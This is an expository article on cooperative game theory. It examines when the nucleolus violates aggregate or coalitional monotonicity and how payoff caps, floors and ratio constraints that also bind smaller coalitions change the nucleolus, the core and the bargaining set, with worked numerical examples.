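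Mirás Calvo, Quinteiro Sandomingo and Sánchez-Rodríguez (2021), in *Considerations on the aggregate monotonicity of the nucleolus and the core-center*, derive a formula for the nucleolus of every three-player game that has an imputation. Applied to the 42-unit game, it gives each player the following share of an additional unit:

| Total T | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
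| 10 to 30 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 30 to 60 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 60 to 80 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| 80 to 100 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 100 to 120 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Above 120 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

The payoffs change continuously with the total, because the total is the worth of the grand coalition and the nucleolus is continuous in the worths. No player's payoff falls as the total grows, but player 3 gains nothing between 80 and 100. In that range, {1} and {2, 3} have equal excesses, as do {2} and {1, 3}, so player 1 receives (T − 40)/2 and player 2 receives (T − 30)/2. Players 1 and 2 therefore each gain half of every additional unit, which leaves none of it for player 3. If a third player also gained half, another player's payoff would have to fall.

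### Can a player lose when the total grows?

In 1974, Nimrod Megiddo proposed aggregate monotonicity, the requirement that no player's payoff should fall if v(N) rises and all other worths stay the same. Mirás Calvo and colleagues prove that the nucleolus satisfies it in every three-player game that has an imputation. This refutes Leng and Parlar's 2010 claim that three-player counterexamples exist.

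With four players, the nucleolus can violate the requirement. Suppose player 4 owns a firm and players 1, 2 and 3 are workers. The owner earns 10 with one worker, 20 with two and 30 with all three. No group earns anything without the owner, and the owner earns nothing alone. The nucleolus is (5, 5, 5, 15).

Now suppose that all four together can earn 32, while every smaller group earns the same as before. The nucleolus becomes (6, 6, 6, 14), so the owner loses one unit although the firm earns two more. The loss continues as the total rises to 40:

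| Total | Each worker | Owner | {1} | {2, 3, 4} | {1, 4} | {4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 15 | −5 | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| 32 | 6 | 14 | −6 | −6 | −10 | −14 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The last four columns show excesses. For each worker i, the excess of {i} is −xᵢ, and the excess of the other three players is 20 − (T − xᵢ). The larger of the two is smallest when

xᵢ = (T − 20)/2,

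which is half of what worker i adds to the full group. Raising the total by 2 raises every worker's contribution by 2, so each worker receives one more unit. Together they receive three more units, one more than the firm has gained, and the owner has to make up the difference. The owner's contribution to the full group also rises by 2, but the owner's excess is so low that it does not affect the division until the total reaches 40.

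This example multiplies all the worths in a game from Mirás Calvo and colleagues by 20. They use the game to show that the centre of gravity of the core also violates aggregate monotonicity. The game is convex and has a large core, so the violation does not depend on an unusual or unstable situation. Hokari (2000), in *The nucleolus is not aggregate-monotonic on the domain of convex games*, had already proved that the nucleolus can violate aggregate monotonicity in convex games with only four players.

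### Megiddo's nine-player game

Megiddo's own counterexample has nine players and an empty core. Britvin and Tarashnina, in *On Monotonicity of the SM-nucleolus and the α-nucleolus*, list its worths:

- Eight coalitions are worth 6. They are {1, 2, 3}, {7, 8, 9} and the six pairs that combine one of players 1, 2 and 3 with player 4 or player 5.
- Four coalitions are worth 9. They are {4, 5, 6} and the three coalitions that add player 7, 8 or 9 to {1, 2, 3, 6}.
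- The whole group is worth 12.
- Every other coalition is worth 1 less than its members receive at (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1).

The division in the last item is the nucleolus. If the whole group's worth rises to 13, the payoffs change as follows:

| Players | Payoff at 12 | Payoff at 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 each | 1.11 each |
| 4, 5 | 2 each | 2.22 each |
| 6 | 2 | 1.89 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1 each | 1.11 each |

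At a total of 12, the twelve coalitions in the first two items all have an excess of 3. They form a balanced collection, so the largest excess is as small as possible when all twelve excesses are equal. When the total rises, each of the twelve must therefore gain the same amount, ⅓.

Players 1, 2 and 3 share this gain, so each receives 1/9 more. The pair {1, 4} must also gain ⅓, so player 4 receives 2/9 more, and the same is true of player 5. Players 4 and 5 together gain 4/9, but {4, 5, 6} may gain only ⅓, so player 6 must lose 1/9. Leaving player 6's payoff unchanged would use money that could reduce a larger complaint elsewhere.

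The same twelve coalitions determine the payoffs until the total reaches 21. By then, player 6's payoff has halved to 1 and everyone else's has doubled.

Britvin and Tarashnina also examine a rule that averages a coalition's ordinary excess with an excess based on how much the whole group would lose if the coalition left. In Megiddo's game, this rule gives the same payoffs as the nucleolus at both totals, so player 6 loses under it too.

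### Is the loss a defect?

The strongest practical objection is that a player can gain by keeping the total down. In the four-player game, the owner would be one unit better off if the owner could prevent the firm's earnings from rising from 30 to 32. Once the firm can earn 32, the owner would also gain one unit from a rule that limits total payments to 30, although the group as a whole would lose two. Under the nucleolus, nobody can gain from a payoff-only cap that the current division already satisfies, but a player can gain from a cap on the total.

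However, Tauman and Zapechelnyuk (2010), in *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, use a four-player economic example to argue that aggregate monotonicity is not always appealing. In the example of the owner and workers, one possible reason is that each worker becomes harder to do without when only the full group becomes more productive, because the owner can still earn only 20 with the other two.

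This is a good reason for the workers to gain, but it does not require the owner to lose. At a total of 32, the division (5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 15.5) is also in the core and gives everyone more than before. The owner loses because the nucleolus gives priority to the largest complaints, not because the loss is needed to keep coalitions from leaving.

### Dividing each complaint by the size of the coalition

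The per-capita nucleolus replaces the excess of each coalition S by

e(S, x)/|S|,

where |S| is the number of players in S, and then minimises the resulting list in the same lexicographic way. A shortfall of 6 counts as 2 per member in a coalition of three, but as 6 in a coalition of one. Mirás Calvo and colleagues list this rule, along with the Shapley value, among those that satisfy aggregate monotonicity.

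The reason is simple for the version without individual rationality. Suppose the total rises by d and each of the n players receives d/n more. A coalition S then gains |S|d/n, so its excess per member falls by d/n, whatever its size. Adding d/n to every payoff therefore doesn't change how any two divisions compare. The new best division is the old one with d/n added to each payoff, which means the rule shares every change in the total equally.

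In the 42-unit game, the per-capita nucleolus is also (4, 14, 24), because the three coalitions with the largest complaint all have two members. The two rules differ at higher totals. With 120 units, the nucleolus gives each player 40, while the per-capita nucleolus gives (30, 40, 50), which keeps the original differences of 10 between successive players.

For the owner and workers, the per-capita nucleolus is (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 22.5) at a total of 30 and (3, 3, 3, 23) at 32, so the owner now gains when the firm's total rises. But at a total of 30, the per-capita rule gives the owner 7.5 units more than the nucleolus does. It divides the complaint of the three players other than worker i by three but leaves worker i's own complaint undivided, so worker i receives only a quarter of what they add to the full group. Someone who adopts the per-capita rule for its monotonicity also has to accept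 this different balance between large and small coalitions.

Dividing an excess by a positive number does not change its sign, so the per-capita nucleolus still lies in the core whenever the core is non-empty. A rule can therefore satisfy aggregate monotonicity and always choose a division in the core when the core is non-empty. In *The aggregate-monotonic core*, Calleja, Rafels and Tijs study the set of divisions that such rules can produce and determine when it includes the whole core.

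### When a smaller coalition becomes more productive

A stronger requirement, coalitional monotonicity, is that when any one coalition's worth rises and all others stay the same, none of its members should receive less. In 1985, H. Peyton Young proved that with five or more players, no rule that selects a single division can satisfy this requirement and always choose from the core when the core is non-empty. In 1998, Housman and Clark extended the result to four players and found that infinitely many rules satisfy both conditions when there are three players.

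In *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, Izquierdo and Rafels give a short proof that uses a market with two buyers and two sellers. In a numerical version, players 1 and 2 are buyers and players 3 and 4 are sellers. A trade between 1 and 3 or between 2 and 4 earns 3 units, while a trade between 1 and 4 or between 2 and 3 earns 2. Each player can trade only once, so any three players earn 3 and all four earn 6. The players have symmetric roles, and the nucleolus gives each 1.5.

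Suppose that players 1, 2 and 3 find a way to earn 6 without player 4. In the core, player 4 now receives nothing. But player 4 can still trade with either buyer and would accept almost any payment, so player 2 must receive at least 3 and player 1 at least 2. This leaves at most 1 for player 3. The new nucleolus is (2.5, 3, 0.5, 0). Player 3 loses 1 unit because players 1, 2 and 3 can now earn more together.

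No core rule can avoid this problem in every case. A coalitionally monotonic rule would have to give player 3 at most 1 before the change, since player 3 may not lose from it. The same argument applies to each of the other players, using a coalition of three that includes that player. The players would then receive at most 4 in total in the original market, but they had 6 to divide. Adding players who contribute nothing extends the proof to larger games.

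Izquierdo and Rafels prove that the conflict remains if a rule may select several divisions, and also if it selects from the bargaining set instead of the core. They quote Michael Maschler's conclusion that people who consider monotonicity essential should sometimes give up the core and should not recommend the nucleolus.

The per-capita nucleolus, which divides each coalition's complaint by its number of members, does not resolve this conflict. *Coalitional games* (2012) shows that it is not monotonic in general, but constructs monotonic core rules for games in which one player is indispensable, like the owner in the example above. *Monotonic core solutions* (Arin Aguirre, 2010) introduces two further monotonicity properties and notes that both the nucleolus and the per-capita nucleolus violate one of them even in convex games.

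### Why creditors do not lose when the estate grows

In the Talmudic bankruptcy problem, the nucleolus never gives a creditor less when the estate is larger, however many creditors there are. This does not contradict the counterexamples, because increasing the estate usually changes the worths of smaller coalitions too.

A coalition's worth here is what the other creditors' claims leave of the estate. With claims of 100, 200 and 300, this is 0 for every single creditor at all three estates in the Talmud, and the other worths and the divisions are as follows:

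| Estate | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓) |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 100 | (50, 75, 75) |
| 300 | 0 | 100 | 200 | (50, 100, 150) |

Up to an estate of 300, half the sum of the claims, every creditor receives the same amount, except that nobody receives more than half their claim. Above 300, every creditor loses the same amount, except that nobody loses more than half their claim. At an estate of 400, for example, the losses total 200 and are split 50, 75 and 75, which leaves payments of 50, 125 and 225. As the estate grows, the common payment rises up to 300 and the common loss falls above 300, so no creditor's payment falls.

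The same conclusion follows from Iñarra and colleagues' proof that only one division agrees with the garment rule for every pair of creditors, because the proof also rules out one creditor losing while another gains when the estate grows.

The changes in the smaller coalitions' worths greatly affect the payments. If the total rose from 100 to 200 but every smaller coalition were still worth 0, the nucleolus would give each creditor 66⅔ instead of giving the three creditors 50, 75 and 75. In the actual bankruptcy game, the larger estate strengthens creditors 2 and 3, because together they can now pay creditor 1 in full and keep 100. Mirás Calvo and colleagues point out that aggregate monotonicity generally does not correspond to a meaningful property of a bankruptcy rule, since it keeps the smaller coalitions' worths fixed.

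The same distinction matters when the amount to be divided falls. Suppose the estate is worth 300, but a court limits total payments to 200. If the limit leaves the smaller coalitions' worths unchanged, {2, 3} is still worth 200 and {1, 3} is still worth 100. Giving creditor 1 anything would leave creditors 2 and 3 with less than 200, so creditor 1 receives nothing, and the nucleolus is (0, 50, 150). If the estate itself is worth only 200, the creditors divide the same total, but the nucleolus is (50, 75, 75), which gives creditor 3 half as much.

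## Constraints that also limit what coalitions can do alone

As with the court's limit in the bankruptcy example, the effect of any constraint on payoffs can depend on whether it also changes what smaller coalitions can obtain. A payoff-only constraint applies to the whole group but not to players who leave it. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* instead applies every constraint to every coalition, which can change the nucleolus even when the constraint rules out no imputation.

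### Constrained games

V(S) is the set of payoff vectors that coalition S can give its members when it acts alone. In a game with transferable utility (TU game), it contains every vector whose payoffs sum to at most v(S). In a constrained game, each vector must also extend to a payoff vector for all players that satisfies every constraint. Members can then no longer divide v(S) freely, so this is a game with non-transferable utility (NTU game).

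The cap x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3, for example, limits {1, 2} and every larger coalition that contains both players. It doesn't limit {1, 3}, because any payoffs to players 1 and 3 satisfy the cap if player 2's payoff is low enough, whether or not player 2 would accept it. If payoffs also had to be nonnegative, the cap would limit player 1 alone to at most 3.

The name "constrained games" comes from Aumann and Drèze, who used it in 1974 for games in which the players are already split into groups and each group divides its own worth. The paper allows any linear constraints, including requirements that payoffs be whole numbers. In its opening example, three brothers divide a box of coins. The eldest must get at least 10/8 of the middle brother's share, and the middle brother must get at least 8/5 of the youngest's.

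### Measuring complaints without a single worth

Once V(S) has a more complicated shape, v(S) − x(S) may overstate what S could gain by leaving. In 1975, Ehud Kalai proposed four conditions that any replacement should satisfy:

- The excess of S depends only on the payoffs of its members.
- If every member of S receives more, the excess falls.
- The excess is 0 when the members' payoffs lie on the boundary of V(S).
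- The excess changes continuously with the payoffs and with V.

The paper's wording of the third condition is too broad. It sets the excess to 0 whenever S cannot give all its members more, which includes payoffs that are far more than S can achieve. Raising such payoffs would leave the excess at 0, contrary to the second condition. Pechersky's *Proportionality in NTU Games* restates Kalai's condition for the boundary only.

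The excess used in the paper, which Kalai also discussed, is the largest total gain that S could share equally among its members:

e(S, x) = the largest t for which S can give each member i the amount xᵢ + t/|S|.

If S must give every member less than x does, t is negative. In a TU game this formula gives v(S) − x(S). A cap of c on S's total replaces v(S) with c if c is smaller. Caps on individual members can reduce the excess further. Suppose {1, 2} could earn 9, the players now receive 2 and 3, and player 1 may receive at most 3. The pair could earn 4 more, but player 1 can gain only 1, so the largest total gain they can share equally is 2.

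### A cap that rules out nothing and changes the answer

The paper's central example has v(N) = 3, v(12) = 5, v(13) = 4 and v(23) = 3, and single players earn 0. At an imputation, the excesses of {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are 2 + x₃, 1 + x₂ and x₁. They add up to 6, so the largest is at least 2. It equals 2 only at (2, 1, 0), which is therefore the nucleolus.

A cap of 3 on each pair's total payoff changes nothing if it restricts only the payoffs. The whole group has only 3 units and no imputation contains a negative payoff, so every imputation already satisfies the cap. If the cap also limits what pairs can obtain alone, {1, 2} and {1, 3} can obtain only 3 instead of 5 and 4. The excesses of {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} then become x₃, x₂ and x₁. These add up to 3, so the largest is at least 1, and it equals 1 only at (1, 1, 1), which is therefore the nucleolus.

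| Coalition | (2, 1, 0), no caps | (1, 1, 1), no caps | (2, 1, 0), capped | (1, 1, 1), capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| {1} | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| {2} | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| {3} | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Before the caps, player 1 received the most because it belonged to both of the more productive pairs. The caps make all three pairs equally productive, and player 1 loses one unit to player 3. The kernel's only point also moves from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

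The paper proves this by identifying the constrained game with a TU game in which every pair is worth 3. The two games have the same feasible payoffs for single players and pairs, but not for N. For example, the vector (4, 0, −1) is feasible in the TU game because it adds up to 3, but it violates a cap in the constrained game by giving players 1 and 2 a total of 4. This difference doesn't affect the result, because such vectors give someone a negative payoff. Both games have the same imputations, and the excess of N is 0 at all of them.

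### Why this cannot happen in a superadditive game

In the central example, unusually, players 1 and 2 earn 5 without player 3 but only 3 with player 3. In a superadditive game, a cap that excludes no imputation never changes the nucleolus.

Let the cap be x(S) ≤ c, where S is smaller than N. At an imputation, S receives the most when every outsider gets only their individual worth. If the cap excludes no imputation, then

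c ≥ v(N) − Σ v(i), summed over the players i outside S.

By superadditivity, the right-hand side is at least v(S). So S can still pay out everything it earns, and its excess is unchanged.

The cap also applies to any larger coalition T that contains S. By superadditivity, v(T) is at most v(N) minus the individual worths of the players outside T. The amount v(T) − x(T) that T could gain is therefore at most

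Σ (xᵢ − v(i)), summed over the players i outside T.

The room left under the cap, c − x(S), is at least the same sum taken over the players outside S. Those players include everyone outside T, and no term in the sum is negative at an imputation. The cap therefore leaves room for T's whole gain even if all of it goes to members of S, so T's excess is also unchanged. The cap doesn't affect a coalition that doesn't contain all of S.

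The cap also creates no new imputations, because any division that gives each player at least their individual worth and leaves money undistributed also leaves room under the cap. The set of imputations and all the excesses on it stay the same, so the nucleolus does too.

The argument works for several such caps at once and requires less than superadditivity. It is enough that N earns at least as much as any coalition T plus what the remaining players would each earn alone. The central example fails this condition for T = {1, 2}, since 5 + 0 is more than 3.

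### Caps that rule out some imputations

Superadditivity gives no such protection once a cap removes part of the triangle, even if the old nucleolus stays inside. In the 42-unit game, players 2 and 3 can earn 40 without player 1, and the nucleolus gives them 38. Different caps on x₂ + x₃ have the following effects:

| Cap on x₂ + x₃ | Nucleolus, payoff-only | Nucleolus, coalition-binding |
|---|---|---|
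| 40 | (4, 14, 24) | (4, 14, 24) |
| 38 | (4, 14, 24) | (5⅓, 13⅓, 23⅓) |
| 36 | (6, 13, 23) | (6⅔, 12⅔, 22⅔) |
| 34 | (8, 12, 22) | (8, 12, 22) |

With the cap at 38, the old nucleolus still satisfies it, so by independence the nucleolus doesn't change under the payoff-only reading. Under the coalition-binding reading, the worth of {2, 3} falls from 40 to 38. The excesses of the three pairs now add up to 4 instead of 6, and setting them equal gives player 1 another 1⅓ units. Players 2 and 3 together get 36⅔, which is 1⅓ below the cap. In the earlier payoff-only cases, a single constraint that the old nucleolus violated always held with equality at the new one. Here the cap changes the nucleolus by reducing what players 2 and 3 can get on their own, even though it doesn't hold with equality at the new nucleolus.

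With a cap of 34, both readings give the division (8, 12, 22), but it is stable only if the cap also binds coalitions. In that case, the three pairs can earn 20, 30 and 34 on their own. These amounts sum to 84, exactly twice the 42 units available, so the division is in the core. If the cap applies only to payoffs, players 2 and 3 could still leave and earn 40 together instead of 34.

(The paper's definition of efficiency also admits some wasteful divisions. Under the cap of 38, for instance, (0, 14, 24) counts as efficient because players 2 and 3 cannot both gain. The nucleolus never selects it, since giving player 1 the unused 4 units lowers some excesses and raises none.)

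By contrast, a cap on the gap between two payoffs, such as x₃ − x₂ ≤ 6, still allows players 2 and 3 to gain equal amounts, because equal gains leave the gap unchanged. The equal-split excess of {2, 3} is therefore still 40 − x₂ − x₃ at every permitted division, and both readings give (5⅓, 15⅓, 21⅓). This agreement depends on measuring complaints by an equal split, since the cap would limit an excess that assigned most of the gain to player 3.

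### The core and the loss of uniqueness

The paper proves that a division in the core of the original game stays in the core under coalition-binding constraints, provided it satisfies them. The constraints only remove payoffs that a coalition could have offered its members, so a coalition that could not improve on the division before still cannot.

Such constraints can also make an empty core nonempty. In one of the paper's examples, players 1, 2 and 3 can get 1, 1 and 2 alone and 4 together, so (1, 1, 2) is the only imputation. The core is empty because players 1 and 2 can earn 3 as a pair, and (1, 1, 2) gives them only 2. Capping the pair's total at 2 still allows this imputation, but the pair can no longer earn more by leaving, so the core becomes (1, 1, 2).

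If the new core is non-empty, it contains the new nucleolus, by a result of Kalai's that the paper extends to this setting. The result holds for caps because caps leave the feasible sets comprehensive, meaning that a coalition that can pay its members certain amounts can also pay them less. If a coalition S can offer all its members more than an imputation x gives them, it can reduce the larger gains until everyone gains the same small amount, so its excess at x is positive. The core is therefore the set of imputations at which no coalition has a positive excess, and the earlier proof applies.

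Even two simple caps can make the nucleolus non-unique. In the 6-unit game, let players 1 and 2 receive at most 4 each, whether or not they cooperate with player 3. The original nucleolus (3, 3, 0) satisfies both caps. The excess of {1, 2} is now the smallest of x₃, 8 − 2x₁ and 8 − 2x₂, so it falls to 0 if player 3 gets nothing or if either player 1 or player 2 receives 4.

| Division | Excess vector |
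|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0) | (0, 0, −3, −3, −3, −3) |
| (4, 1, 1) | (0, −1, −1, −2, −4, −5) |
| (1, 4, 1) | (0, −1, −1, −2, −4, −5) |

The last two divisions tie for the nucleolus. At their midpoint, (2.5, 2.5, 1), players 1 and 2 both have room to gain, and the excess of {1, 2} rises to 1. The uniqueness proof for TU games relied on the fact that a coalition's excess at the midpoint never exceeds the larger of its excesses at the two ends.

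This outcome is hard to recommend as a division of 6 units. At (4, 1, 1), players 1 and 2 together receive 5 and could earn 6, but the pair has no complaint because player 1 cannot gain from leaving. Player 2 could gain but needs player 1's consent. One could reasonably expect player 1 to agree to a move that leaves player 1 no worse off, but the equal-split excess counts a gain only if every member of the coalition gains.

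Pechersky applies Kalai's proof to a related excess and finds that the nucleolus, when it exists, has only finitely many points. It is a single point if each coalition's payoffs are subject to a single linear limit.

### Floors and coalitions with nothing to offer

A guaranteed minimum can leave a coalition with no feasible payoffs. In an example from the paper, three players earn 3 together, every smaller coalition earns 0, and players 1 and 2 must get at least 2 between them. If these two left, they would earn 0 and could not meet that minimum, so V(12), their set of feasible payoffs, is empty. The paper interprets this to mean that the pair will never leave.

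The excess of {1, 2} is minus infinity, which is by convention the largest t in an empty set. Kalai's conditions don't cover this case because, like the general theory of Maschler and colleagues, they assume non-empty sets and excesses that are ordinary numbers and vary continuously. In this example, the excess is minus infinity at every division, so one can drop {1, 2}, and the nucleolus is (1, 1, 1) with or without the demand. If a floor always removes the same coalitions, one can use Dornai and Pintér's conditions for games in which only some coalitions count to check whether a unique prenucleolus remains.

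Serious trouble starts when the removed coalition was protecting someone. In the 6-unit game, suppose player 1 is guaranteed at least 1 unit. The nucleolus (3, 3, 0) satisfies this, so a payoff-only guarantee changes nothing. If the guarantee binds every coalition, player 1 acting alone would have to receive 1 unit out of a worth of 0. The excess of {1} is then minus infinity, and so is that of {1, 3} whenever player 3 gets nothing and player 1 gets less than 2. (Those two earn 0 together, so they would have to cut their payoffs by x₁ in total. An equal cut would leave player 1 with x₁/2, which is below the guarantee.)

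| Division | {1, 2} | {3} | {2} | {2, 3} | {1, 3} | {1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −∞ |
| (1, 5, 0) | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −∞ | −∞ |

The second division has the smaller excess vector, so it is the nucleolus. The guarantee was meant to protect player 1, but it reduces this player's payoff by 2 units because the coalitions that would have complained on player 1's behalf no longer can. A lower positive guarantee leaves player 1 with even less. With a guarantee of 0.01, player 1 receives 0.01, but with a guarantee of 0 the nucleolus is (3, 3, 0) again.

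**Fixed ratios.** A constraint can also distort an excess without emptying any set. Suppose player 2 must receive exactly twice as much as player 1 in the 6-unit game. The permitted divisions are (a, 2a, 6 − 3a), with a between 0 and 2. Players 1 and 2 could leave and take 2 and 4, so the only core division is (2, 4, 0), which is also the payoff-only nucleolus. But adding the same positive amount to a and 2a breaks the ratio, so the equal-split excess of {1, 2} is 0 at every permitted division. The result therefore depends on the remaining excesses, which are lowest at (1.5, 3, 1.5). There, players 1 and 2 together receive only 4.5 of the 6 units they could take by leaving.

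The new nucleolus can lie outside a non-empty core when the feasible sets are not comprehensive. The paper states its result about the core for all constrained games, but with the equal-split excess the result requires comprehensive feasible sets.

The same applies to existence. The paper again relies on Kalai to conclude that a closed and bounded set of imputations has a nucleolus. Its example of a strict inequality already showed that the set must be closed. Another example keeps the 2 : 1 ratio and the total of 6, but lets {1, 2} and {1, 3} earn 3 each and all other smaller coalitions 0. If a is at most 1, {1, 2} can give its members their current payoffs, and its excess is 0. If a is above 1, it can't, and cutting both payoffs equally would break the ratio, so its excess is minus infinity. The largest excess is then that of {1, 3}, which is 2a − 3. This falls towards −1 as a falls towards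 1, but at a = 1 the excess of {1, 2} jumps back to 0. No division is therefore best, even though every constraint is linear and includes its boundary.

**The bargaining set.** Constraints can leave the bargaining set empty, as the paper claims, but the paper's proof fails under the paper's own definition. The constraints in the proof permit only the vector (0, 1, 1, 1), which restricts the pair {1, 2} to payoffs of 0 and 1. Yet the proof relies on an objection by that pair with payoffs of ⅓ and 5/3.

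The 6-unit game is a valid example. If player 3 is guaranteed 6, the only imputation is (0, 0, 6). Player 1 can object by offering player 2 an equal split of the 6 units the two of them earn without player 3. To reply without player 1, player 3 would need at least 6 alone or 9 together with player 2, but both coalitions earn 0. The bargaining set is therefore empty, while the nucleolus is (0, 0, 6) because that is the only imputation.

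### Other ways to measure the complaint

These failures come partly from requiring equal gains. Pechersky studies a proportional excess, the factor by which a coalition could multiply all its members' payoffs. For a TU game, this is v(S)/x(S). Scaling payoffs preserves their ratio, just as adding equal amounts preserves the gap between them, so at (1.5, 3, 1.5) this measure would reflect that players 1 and 2 could move from 1.5 and 3 to 2 and 4. But Pechersky's theory assumes comprehensive sets, so it does not cover the 2:1 constraint either.

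The proportional excess also reflects a different judgement about fairness. A coalition entitled to 1,000 and one entitled to 10 have equal complaints if each receives half, although the first lacks 500 and the second only 5. Pechersky defends this by observing that a poor person will protest over a loss that a large company would hardly notice. For TU games, the proportional excess gives a different rule from Schmeidler's nucleolus.

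Researchers have not settled on one excess for NTU games. Iñarra and colleagues call the existing generalizations "somewhat problematic". Christensen (1991), in *On the Nucleolus of General Cooperative Games*, notes several competing proposals and uses a modified reduced game property to single out one. The thesis *NTU prenucleoli* still treats the extension to all NTU games as an open problem. It proposes a class of excess functions that give a single point and obey a version of Kohlberg's test. One member is also covariant, and is consistent with respect to a reduced game that extends Davis and Maschler's.

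Coalition-binding constraints also make it computationally harder to decide whether the core is non-empty. The paper shows that this problem is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes for constrained games than for TU games, even without whole-number variables. Checking whether a given division is in the core gets no harder unless the constraints contain auxiliary whole-number variables. The paper leaves the complexity of the nucleolus to future work.

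### Which reading fits

The choice between the two readings depends on whether the constraint would still apply to players who left. Suppose a regulator limits what two suppliers may jointly earn from any customer. The limit would still apply if they left to form a separate venture, so it reduces their bargaining power and should be treated as coalition-binding. If the limit appears only in the joint venture's charter, the suppliers can escape it by leaving, and the payoff-only reading is right.

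The appropriate division of a shared budget depends on whether the budget also limits what smaller groups can collect. If the 3 units in the central example are a fund that any group may draw on, players 1 and 2 could never have collected 5, and the appropriate division is (1, 1, 1). If players 1 and 2 could earn 5 elsewhere, it is (2, 1, 0). The constraint x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 3 limits only the whole group under the paper's definition, because any pair's payoffs can be completed with a negative number for the third player. To represent a fund that limits every group, the model needs a separate cap for each pair or a rule against negative payoffs.

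If all three players in the 6-unit game agree to guarantee player 1 a unit, their contract usually ends when the group breaks up, so it doesn't limit smaller coalitions and the nucleolus stays at (3, 3, 0). A minimum wage does limit them, because any coalition that employs player 1 must pay it. But player 1 is not owed a minimum wage when working for nobody, so {1} should keep its worth of 0 and its complaint should still count. Exempting {1} from the guarantee is enough to return the nucleolus to (3, 3, 0).
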